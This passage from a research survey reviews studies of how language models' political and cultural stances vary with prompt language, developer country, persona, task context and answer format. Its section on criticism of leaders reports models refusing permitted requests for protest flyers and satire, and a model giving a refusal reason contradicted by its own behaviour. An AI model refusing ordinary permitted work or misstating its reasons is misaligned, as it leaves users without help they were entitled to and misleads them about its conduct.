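Here $p_k$ is the share of texts with stance $k$, and $H$ is larger when the texts are spread more evenly over the stances. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, but it doesn't show which one is more positive. Across all 60 issues, the divergence averaged 0.066 for language and 0.056 for origin, a small difference that was barely statistically significant. Language had the larger effect on 19 of the 30 China-related issues, and origin had the larger effect on 20 of the 30 US-related issues.

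The abstract names sovereignty and human rights as areas where language dominates, but the issue-level results include two large exceptions. The divergence for origin was 0.47 on the treatment of Uyghurs and 0.41 on Tibet, the two largest origin effects in the study, while the divergence for language was 0.17 on both. Language clearly dominated on other subjects, including China's response to COVID-19 (0.23 against 0.02 for origin) and its push for technological self-reliance (0.21 against 0.01).

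American models can also differ widely from one another. When writing in Chinese about China-related issues, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 were 24 points apart, which is as large as the average gap between the American and Chinese models under the same conditions.

### Descriptions of political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues covered more countries in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024; journal version 2026) and did not choose the political dimensions in advance. They asked 19 models to "tell me about" 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in each of the six official United Nations languages that the model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then read each description and rated what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

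The researchers tagged each person with political labels, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. They averaged the ratings for each of the 61 labels and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. The first component explained 54.7% of the variance and ranged from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second explained 11.3% and separated criticism of China from support for a multipolar, free-market world.

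The large first component doesn't necessarily reflect a single tendency. Each "respondent" in this analysis was a model in one language, so the component partly describes differences between languages. Answers in English, French and Spanish were mostly on the progressive side, with those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian on the other. The labels also overlap because one person can have several, which makes a large first component more likely.

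Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The American group was more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese group was more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because the prompt language and the developer's country both differ between the groups, this comparison can't separate their effects. Buyl and colleagues also averaged the results by language and by region, and found similar divisions. However, not every model supported every language, so the regional averages cover different mixtures of languages.

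The models also rated their own descriptions, so a low score could mean that a model wrote a harsher description or that it rated a similar one more harshly. The researchers subtracted each language's average, which removes any general tendency to give higher ratings in that language but not a tendency to use the ends of the scale more often.

Models from the same country also differed substantially. When prompted in English, Gemini was more favourable than Grok to figures associated with equality and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Claude and GPT-4o were closer to Grok, and Meta's Llama models were closer to Gemini. Among Chinese models prompted in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's model to China and Russia. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

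Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass to seven open models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen-3 and Aya-Expanse, in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of every statement. Rewording alone can move a compass score by three points in English, so a gap between two languages means little unless it is larger than the variation within each of them. Positions differed significantly between languages and between model families, and larger models were consistently further towards the libertarian left. GYROval's model rankings, however, were nearly the same in English and Russian.

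### Democratic and authoritarian leanings

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested five American models, two Chinese models and the French Ministral-8B in English and Mandarin. They used the F-scale, a set of 30 statements rated from 1 to 6, on which higher scores are more authoritarian. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, and the difference was statistically significant for four. Most scored below the midpoint of 3.5 in both languages, but Llama 4 Maverick reached 3.86 in Mandarin.

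Agreeing with an F-scale statement counts as authoritarian, so a model that simply agreed more often in Mandarin would also score higher. Some evidence suggests that a model's tendency to agree can vary with language. Hirose and Uchida (2025), in *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash hundreds of yes-or-no questions in four languages. Some of the questions were opposites, such as whether A is better than B and whether B is better than A. In Japanese, GPT-4o-mini tended to answer yes to both. Nobody seems to have run the same check on the F-scale in Mandarin.

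The second test in the democracy study has a partial control for this problem, because it covers democratic as well as authoritarian leaders. The models answered 39 approval questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, which the researchers converted to a score from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). Averaged over the eight models, the published scores are:

| | English | Mandarin | Change |
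|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian leaders | −0.07 | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| Democratic leaders | +0.11 | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Gap | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.06 |

The gaps and changes come from unrounded scores. Authoritarian leaders scored higher in Mandarin, but democratic leaders did too, and this shared rise accounts for more than half of the authoritarian leaders' gain. The gap between the two groups narrowed for six of the eight models and widened slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 refused many of the questions, so their scores are less informative. The result is better described as a weaker preference for democratic leaders in Mandarin than as a preference for authoritarian ones.

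The developer's country made little visible difference in English. DeepSeek V3's and Qwen3's ratings of authoritarian leaders fell within the range of the five American models, as did the gaps between their ratings of democratic and authoritarian leaders. The largest change between languages was in the French model, whose score for authoritarian leaders rose from −0.21 to +0.28.

In a third test, the researchers asked the models to name role models of 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 14% of the names given in English and 19% of those given in Mandarin as authoritarian political figures. Some of the models may have interpreted "role model" as a famous leader. When the researchers defined the term as someone who benefits society, authoritarian figures became less common but did not disappear.

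Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, controlled better for general positivity by including questions that weren't about China. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated each pair of answers into one language, and had nine research assistants pick the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. For questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For the other questions, they picked it about half the time, as expected by chance. When a language model judged the answers about China instead, it picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 84% of the time for answers from GPT-4o and 88% for answers from Claude Opus, so the effect was not limited to the weakest model.

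### Votes at the United Nations

UN General Assembly votes also let researchers compare models with real governments. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, told four models to vote on 5,602 resolutions from 1946 to 2012 as the delegate of an unnamed country. They measured the models' agreement with 200 real delegations using Cohen's kappa.

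All four models agreed most with delegations from Latin America and from West and Central Africa. Their agreement with the major powers did not match the developer's country. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 agreed with China's votes less than chance would predict, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them more than chance would predict. The United States ranked 181st of 200 delegations in agreement with Gemini, although the other three models agreed slightly with American votes. Even Gemini's highest agreement scores were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.35.

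*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) placed countries and models on a common scale using a method from international relations. The method estimates positions from votes for, votes against and abstentions, and links different years through recurring resolutions. Every model was further from the United States than from any other country in the comparison. GPT-5's average distance was 2.41 from the United States and 0.25 from Russia (counting the Soviet Union as the same actor). The paper warns against inferring a model's international alignment from its developer's home country.

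This evidence does not show that GPT-5 is pro-Russian. The United States often votes against resolutions that most countries support, so a model that approves of most resolutions about peace or development will end up far from the US voting record. The models also used the three voting options very differently, so response bias is hard to rule out. Still, both studies are hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply side with their developer's country.

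### Criticism of political leaders

In July 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots were less willing to criticise repressive governments. The primary source is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board tested ten models in March 2026, using developer interfaces instead of the chatbots themselves.

The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each, it asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. The models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive group and 14% for the permissive one. The report gives both rates for eight models:

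| Model | Developer's country | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | US | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | US | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 16% | 59% |

(A separate table in the report, about Taiwan, conflicts with some of these figures. Its numbers would fit if the Gemini rows were swapped with the DeepSeek rows and the two GPT rows with each other, so that table is probably the one with the mistake.)

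The two Chinese models don't stand out in this list. An American model has the largest gap, and two models from Google differ from each other as much as DeepSeek and Grok do. The study used only English prompts, so it doesn't show whether people writing in Thai or Turkish would get more refusals.

It also does not establish that speech laws cause the refusals, because the two groups of places differ in many other ways, including how dangerous a protest would be. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. This looks more like caution about a sensitive topic than compliance with a law. Some refusals mentioned laws against insulting royalty, but the Oversight Board notes that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded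 that it could not make protest flyers about any world leader, but it made all five that the Board requested about Donald Trump.

Reluctance to criticise a government is also different from approval of it. The Board also asked whether people should support each target, and the models refused 41% of these opinion questions for both restrictive and permissive places. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive one, usually citing human rights, even though it refused 30% of the requests to criticise them. A single "pro-government" score would not distinguish between these two tendencies.

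### What causes the differences

Researchers can give the same model both language versions of a prompt, so the language effect is causal in the sense that changing the prompt changes the answer. But translation can change a question's meaning as well as its language, and some issue names in the US–China study do not match exactly across languages.

Only two US-related issues had a language effect significantly larger than the origin effect, and both have imperfect translations. One is "the strengthening of China-Russia in opposition to the U.S.", which the Chinese version words as strengthening cooperation between the two countries. The other is "U.S. sports governance", which in Chinese is closer to "sports management". The largest language effect in the study was for "Chinese foreign influence campaigns". The English phrase suggests covert manipulation, while the Chinese one could describe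 an ordinary effort to gain influence abroad. Translation can't explain every large language effect, since "China's push for tech self-reliance" has a close Chinese equivalent and still produced one of the largest.

Training data is a plausible cause of the remaining effect, and Waight and colleagues tested it. They continued training an open model, Llama 2 13B, on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, and so did ordinary Chinese web pages, so the cause was not only extra training on Chinese text. The scripted articles also had less effect on answers in most other languages. The experiment shows that state media can produce a language effect like the one in commercial models,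 but it doesn't show how much of the effect in those models comes from state media.

Researchers can't assign a developer to a country the way they can choose a prompt's language, so the evidence on origin is weaker. Chinese and American companies differ in the data they collect, the laws they must follow, the people who rate their models' answers and the customers they want. Lim and Röttger therefore call their results on origin descriptive, not causal.

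The small number of developers is also a problem. The US–China study has thousands of responses but only two models from each country. If origin made no difference, both Chinese models would still score above both American ones one time in six, because there are six equally likely ways to choose which two of the four models score highest. The paper's very small p-values show that these four models differ, but not that Chinese and American models differ in general.

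*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) removed some of these confounders by comparing models from the same company before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chatbot. Seven such pairs had to choose between countries in 28 matchups, in English, French and Chinese. Post-training shifted six of the seven towards the developer's own country or region. The shift also depended on the language of the prompt, and the model from the French company Mistral favoured France only when the questions were in French. Both models in a pair share the same original training data, so differences in that data can't explain the shift. The comparison doesn't show whether the companies intended the shift, or whether it came from legal requirements, the raters or the examples used.

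## Experiments that vary the task, role or persona

A model's answers can change with the task or persona it is given, even when the language stays the same. People ask the same chatbot for a school essay, a Reddit post or the likely opinion of an accountant in Jordan. Researchers disagree about what the resulting differences mean. Some think each model has one set of preferences, which a good enough test can recover. Others think a model contains many perspectives and the context selects one.

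### One set of preferences or many perspectives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue for a single set. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, and had 23 models choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a statistical model in which each event has an average utility $\mu$ (how much the language model prefers it) and a variance $\sigma^2$:

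$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If the average utilities are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the event with the higher average 84% of the time.

A good fit means that one scale predicts most of the choices. The fit improved as models became more capable, and the largest models had circular preferences (x over y, y over z, but z over x) less than 1% of the time. When the researchers asked for free-text answers to questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

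Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* that a model has many perspectives, rather than resembling an individual, because it is trained on text by many kinds of writers. In their view, every prompt brings out one of these perspectives. A perspective is broader than a character, since even a log file or a piece of code has a perspective.

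Their main evidence comes from giving Schwartz's and Hofstede's questionnaires to a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in contexts that should not affect the answers. They put a Wikipedia paragraph about a music genre before each question, held a short conversation about chess or grammar first, or presented the question as computer code. The conversation topic and the text format each significantly affected scores on all ten Schwartz values and all six Hofstede dimensions. For example, GPT-3.5 scored lower on benevolence when the question came in C++ code than when it came in a chat. Some of these shifts may not involve values, because an odd format could make a model answer more randomly. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) takes a similar view of newer models, treating cultural patterns as products of training and deployment conditions instead of internalised beliefs.

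The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model's preferences could be coherent within each context but differ between contexts. In one of their own experiments, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. One model can produce at least two very different sets of preferences, so finding one coherent set doesn't show that it is the only one.

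### Country rankings in five kinds of writing

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the kind of text the model was writing, a more ordinary change of context than telling it to be Donald Trump. The study collected over 1.2 million choices from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Each prompt began with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post", followed by two options and an instruction to reason within that context before choosing. Other versions specified a news article, a school essay or a vlog script, and a neutral version specified no kind of text. The models could write up to 768 tokens (words or word fragments) before answering.

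The first task was based on a study by Francisco Kerche and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million paired questions about places. According to Trhlik and colleagues, that study found the model systematically favoured the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries. Kerche and colleagues call this the "silicon gaze" and consider it a built-in feature of generative AI.

The new study used 15 countries and six questions. Four were subjective: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two, on democracy and life expectancy, have more objective answers. For each model and question, the study compared the choices made in every pair of contexts, in 300 tests overall. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the tests, while chance would produce about 5%. The share ranged from 15 of 60 tests for Llama 3.1 8B to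 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

To see whether context matters more than wording, Trhlik and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for Llama 3.3 70B. Paraphrasing significantly changed the model's choices in 3 of 30 tests (10%), compared with 22 of 60 (37%) when they changed the context. Changing the sampling temperature had a significant effect in 8 of 150 tests (5%).

The table shows how this affected Llama's preference for the Global North. The gap is the average rank of the southern countries minus that of the northern ones. A gap of zero means no preference, and the maximum of 7.5 means every northern country ranks above every southern one.

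| Context | Gap on subjective questions | Same, with paraphrased instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Most of the difference comes from the vlog script. On the two objective questions, the gap was 7.50 in every context. Individual countries' ranks also changed fairly little. On the subjective questions, a country moved by about one place out of 15 between contexts. When only the wording changed, it moved by about a third of a place, measured over all six questions.

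Compared with their own averages, all five models were more favourable to the Global South in vlog scripts and to the Global North in the neutral version. An audit that uses only neutral prompts would therefore tend to exaggerate a preference for the North. Qwen, Mistral and Claude leaned towards the Global South on the subjective questions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all generative AI favours the North. This result doesn't refute the original finding about GPT-4o-mini, because none of the five models came from OpenAI and the original study asked 311 questions, while this one asked six.

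The written reasoning doesn't explain the context effect. When Llama 3.3 70B had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning, the number of significant differences rose from 22 to 41 out of 60.

### Trade-offs between lives, money and other outcomes

The second task repeated part of the utility experiment with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved and events such as nuclear war. The broad order of preferences was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, mostly because outcomes such as nuclear war were unattractive in every context.

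Outcomes ranked close together moved more between contexts. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts, with the largest shifts in the animal and human-life categories. In a school essay, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in a vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

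Mazeika and colleagues had also converted utilities into exchange rates. For $N$ units of some good, such as lives saved in one country, they fitted the curve

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

and found the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. Suppose $a$ is 1 for American lives, and one Japanese life has a utility 2.3 higher than one American life. Then $\ln N = 2.3$, so about 10 American lives are worth one Japanese life, which is roughly the rate they reported for GPT-4o. If another context cut the gap in half, the rate would fall to about 3. Modest changes in utility can thus produce large changes in an exchange rate.

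Trhlik and colleagues used a simpler measure. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and divided one outcome's utility by another's. The shift for a pair of outcomes is the largest ratio across contexts divided by the smallest. Suppose that averting a death has a utility of 3.0 in a school essay and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1.5, a ratio of 2. In a news article, the utilities are 3.0 and 1.0, a ratio of 3. If the ratios in the other contexts fall between these two, the shift is 3/2, or 1.5 times. The models' median shifts ranged from 1.69 times for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 times for Claude, and averaged 2.47 times across the five models.

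There are several reasons to be cautious about the 2.47 figure:

- It compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest, so random error tends to increase it. The paraphrasing and temperature checks covered only the country task, so it isn't clear how large the shift would be without any change of context. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55 times.
- The ratios depend on the zero point. If a model came to dislike "no change" by one more unit, the scores of 3.0 and 1.5 would become 4.0 and 2.5, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.6 even though the gap between the two outcomes stayed the same. Mistral did rate "no change" much lower in Reddit posts.
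- The shift was smaller without written reasoning. Qwen's median was 2.33 times with it and 1.36 times without it.

The shifts are also hard to express in money. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double, because the ratio between the utility of a life and that of a large sum changed by a factor of 1.89 at the median. This follows only if utility is proportional to money. On a logarithmic scale where $10,000 scores 2 and $100 million scores 4, doubling the utility from 2 to 4 takes 10,000 times as much money. The evidence that trade-offs vary with context is reasonably good, but the size of the variation is uncertain.

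### Why a new context is not just a paraphrase

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities they measured were robust. They asked the questions in seven languages, including the original English, introduced typing errors, reworded the question, relabelled the options and placed the question after unrelated software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. However, they ran the checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and none of the checks changed the purpose of the answer. Even after reading software logs, the model was still answering a question about preferences, whereas choosing a side for a news article would change the audience, the tone and perhaps the speaker.

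Averaging over paraphrases of a question gives a more stable estimate of the model's answer, but averaging over different tasks, such as writing a news article and writing a vlog script, may give a result that doesn't describe the model's behavior in either.

The conclusion also depends on the choice of statistic. A correlation over hundreds of outcomes, from kayaks to asteroid impacts, mostly reflects their broad order, which also held across the five contexts. Their average rank correlation was 0.96, so they might have passed a robustness check of this kind. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the broad order or the finer trade-offs matter more. The finer trade-offs matter more for a claim about how a model values lives in different countries.

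Differences in measurement may also help explain why unrelated text shifted GPT-3.5's questionnaire scores but barely affected GPT-4o's utilities. Kovač and colleagues tested whether each average score changed at all, which is a much more sensitive test than a correlation over hundreds of outcomes. They also tested an older model and used rating scales instead of paired choices, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

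### Answering as a person from another country

Cultural prompting asks a model to answer as a person from a given country. In the experiments so far, except the one with politicians, the prompt left the voice open. Tao and colleagues tried cultural prompting on the cultural map, telling each of their five GPT models that it was born and living in each of 107 countries and territories in turn. They then measured how far each answer was from the country's real position.

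| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries that moved closer can be misleading by itself. It was high for GPT-3, but the average distance barely fell. When the prompt mentioned the country, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and its distance from Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48.

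One possible reason is again that a model answers like one person, while a country's position is an average. If 60% of people in a country say that most people can be trusted, the country's score also reflects the 40% who disagree. A model that answers as a typical resident may say "most can be trusted" every time. Over ten questions, this would place the model too far from the centre of the map, even if it had accurate information about the country. The model could also be exaggerating national stereotypes, and distances alone can't separate the two explanations.

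### Occupations and invented people

Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, replaced the country with one of 234 occupations, as in "an average human being working as an accountant". They tested five open models, including Llama 4 and GPT-OSS-120B. The answers varied by occupation but mostly stayed on the self-expression side of the map, near Western countries. Designer and counsellor personas were further towards self-expression, auditor and cybersecurity analyst personas were more secular, and personas with religious occupations were more traditional. The study doesn't compare these answers with surveys of people in those jobs, so the differences could be accurate, stereotyped or some of each.

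Detailed personas can move a model much further. Greco and colleagues defined ten cultural variables, such as religiosity, trust, happiness and national pride, and had GPT-OSS-20B write a fictional person for each of the 93,312 possible combinations. A language model then answered the map's questions as each person. Without a persona, the answers were secular and self-expressive. With personas, they spread widely over the map, but the descriptions stated many of the attitudes that the questions asked about. A model told that someone is very happy and trusts most people needs little cultural knowledge to answer questions about happiness and trust.

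Kovač and colleagues tested whether they could control the values 16 models expressed by telling each model to hold certain ones. They scaled all scores from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average score on the other values from the average on the requested ones. GPT-3.5 reached 0.68 on Schwartz's values, but no model exceeded 0.28 on Hofstede's dimensions. Several small or older models stayed near zero on every questionnaire. The ability to adopt a perspective therefore depends on both the model and the questions. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, so their low scores are probably weak evidence about current models.

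The details a persona leaves out may reveal more about a model's defaults than those it includes. GPT-OSS-20B had to choose a plausible country for each of its fictional people, and it most often chose countries in North America and Europe, with the United States first. The occupational prompts didn't mention a country either, and the answers stayed close to Western ones. In both cases, the model seems to have filled the gaps with its usual assumptions. But those prompts were in English, and it isn't obviously a mistake to assume that an English-speaking accountant lives in a Western country.

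### Several tendencies or different imagined writers

A ghostwriter can write a cautious news article and then an excitable vlog script without changing their own views, and the same could be true of a model. If it has learned that vloggers like lively places and that school essays sound respectable, its choices should change with the context, and those changes would reflect what it has learned about writers.

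Cultural prompting is clearly imitation, since the prompt asks for it. Some of the results of Trhlik and colleagues also look like imitation. In Reddit posts, Claude ranked being in debt higher than it did elsewhere and was relatively favourable to a crash in American house prices. It seems more likely that Claude was writing what a Reddit user might say, perhaps as a joke or on behalf of people who can't afford a house, than that the word "Reddit" made it value debt. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in preferences from a change in the model's estimate of what the user expects.

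Tao and colleagues checked the accuracy of the imitation against surveys and found that naming the country didn't improve it for 19–29% of countries. The study of deployment contexts didn't compare the vlog scripts with the opinions of real vloggers, so the accuracy of that imitation is unknown. A useful experiment would be to have a model write the vlog script and then ask it, outside the script, which country it would recommend. If its recommendation stayed the same regardless of the script, imitation would be the better explanation. If the recommendation changed with the script, the context would be affecting more than the voice the model writes in.

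A model can also be sensitive to context without having several tendencies. The several-tendencies hypothesis concerns whether a model's positions on different issues go together. A model that moved left on every issue in a Reddit post and right on every issue in a news article would be very sensitive to context, but its politics would have only one dimension. To test both ideas, researchers would need to measure positions on the same issues in every context and see whether those positions move together. The country and utility experiments didn't cover taxes, policing or religion, so they can't be used for this test. GYROval comes closer because it scored two axes in four roles. The models at the top and bottom of its rankings mostly kept their places.

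A slant in an AI-written news article may be the model's default, or it may come from the role of journalist. The difference matters little to the article's readers but more for predicting what the model will write in other tasks. A default slant should appear in many kinds of writing, while one that comes from playing a journalist could disappear when the model is given a different role.

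## Whether ratings, choices and free text show the same values

Keeping the situation the same and changing only the form of the answer is a stricter test than giving the model a new task or persona. The model can rate a proposed response, choose between two responses, or write its own. If it has one set of values, all three answers should reflect that set.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, give an example in which a model's ratings, choices and free text differed. They showed GLM-4.7-Flash a situation in which divorce was a possibility, with five ready-made responses. When the model rated each response alone, it gave the highest score to one about personal growth and a support network. When it chose between two at a time, a different response won all eight of its comparisons (two against each of the other four, once in each order). When it wrote its own answer, it suggested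 consulting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources.

Ratings, choices and free text can differ without contradicting each other. A model can rate all five responses highly, but choosing between them means giving something up. In free text, the model selects which considerations to raise, and a second program must then infer which values the text expresses. Different advice can also serve the same value. For example, a lawyer and a support network could both offer security.

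### Ratings and choices

The full study covers 5,144 situations from four existing collections, ranging from everyday dilemmas to decisions about deploying AI. Chetvergov and colleagues tested 35 configurations, each a particular version of a model with fixed settings. All were open-weight, most had 7 to 35 billion parameters, and 15 were base models. The ratings used six phrases, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

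To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers gave each pair of responses a score $s$. It is 1 if the model chose the response it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They then averaged over the four collections, with $\bar{s}_b$ as the mean score in collection $b$:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b=1}^{4}(\bar{s}_b - 0.5)$$

The median effect was 0.197 across the 17 configurations with enough data to calculate it, so choices matched ratings about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ties pull this figure towards 50%. If 30% of pairs were tied, for example, the model would have picked the higher-rated response in about 78% of the untied pairs.

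Chetvergov and colleagues count the relationship between ratings and choices as supported for 10 of the 17 configurations, with a median effect of 0.228. The effect was positive in all four collections and statistically significant overall for each of the 17, but seven did not count as supported because too many of their answers were in an unusable format. Most of the 18 configurations with no result were base models, which often don't follow instructions about format.

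The order of the options also affected the choices. Of the 18 configurations that met the requirements for this test, ten favored the first option and eight the second. The effect was largest for Ministral 8B, which picked the first option about 66% of the time. The smallest effect was under two percentage points, which matters only when two responses are nearly equally attractive. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so they could separate a preference for a response from a preference for a position, which was not possible in GYROval's main experiment.

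In another test, the models chose between their own earlier free-text answers and the ready-made responses. A score of +1 means a model always preferred its own answer, whichever was shown first, and −1 means it always preferred the alternative. All 17 eligible configurations favored their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. This large preference may have little to do with values. The researchers had asked the models to explain what to do and why, so the models may have preferred the extra detail or their own style.

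### Profiles from free text depend on the scorer

The researchers also estimated a profile of Schwartz's ten values from each kind of answer and compared the rankings of the values. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free text, and 0.50 between choices and free text. With only ten values to rank, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the two free-text correlations are weak evidence of similarity for any one model.

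Part of the drop probably comes from the method. The rating and choice profiles use the same value labels for the ready-made responses, so a labelling mistake affects both and can make them look more alike. Free-text answers have to be labelled separately, which introduces new mistakes. The profiles also measure slightly different things, because ratings and choices compare responses to the same situation, while the free-text profile depends partly on which values the situation brings up.

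None of the 35 configurations met the study's standard for a shared profile, which required usable value profiles for at least 80% of the situations in every collection. The main scorer, ValueLlama, found no values in 46.9% of the free answers, and even the configuration with the best coverage reached only 78% overall. The models therefore could not have passed, whatever their values were. In all 18 configurations where the researchers could compare ratings with free text, the two were slightly more similar when they came from the same situation than when they came from different ones.

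Three people labelled 200 of the free answers, which gives a rough check on how good the scorers are. The last column shows how often a scorer ranks a value that most labellers found in a text above one that most did not.

| Scorer | Free answers with at least one value | Agreement with people (0.50 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama (main scorer) | 53.1% | 0.585 |
| DeBERTa classifier | 96.3% | 0.784 |
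| FULCRA | 97.1% | 0.893 (91 answers only) |

ValueLlama, the main scorer, did worst, although the comparison is somewhat unfair. The test labels recorded only whether a value was present, while ValueLlama is also meant to detect whether the text supports or opposes that value. FULCRA has a different problem in that it finds several values in almost every answer, and the top two are usually nearly tied. The people also agreed with one another only moderately.

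The lowest correlation in the study is between free text and a standard 40-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire. The median over 14 configurations was 0.037, with a range from −0.18 to 0.46. The published average rankings make it possible to check this figure roughly:

| Value | Questionnaire | Ratings | Choices | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
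| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The first and last columns average over different numbers of models, but they correlate at 0.15, which makes the near-zero median plausible. However, the correlation depends heavily on how the free answers are scored. ValueLlama ranks universalism ninth in them, while the DeBERTa classifier in the table above ranks it first. Moving only that value from ninth to first would raise the correlation from 0.15 to 0.48. The low correlation is therefore good evidence that a questionnaire can't replace free text scored this way, but much weaker evidence that the models' values change.

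People show a similar gap between general and specific questions. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected questionnaire responses and answers about concrete situations from over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. People's questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted their priorities in the situations. So a low correlation between a model's general and specific answers does not show an incoherence unique to language models.

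### Choices between cultures and the reasons given for them

A model can also make a choice and explain it in the same answer. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas adapted from CDEval, each with ten possible solutions. Each solution corresponded to a different group of countries from GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies, but the models did not see the groups' names.

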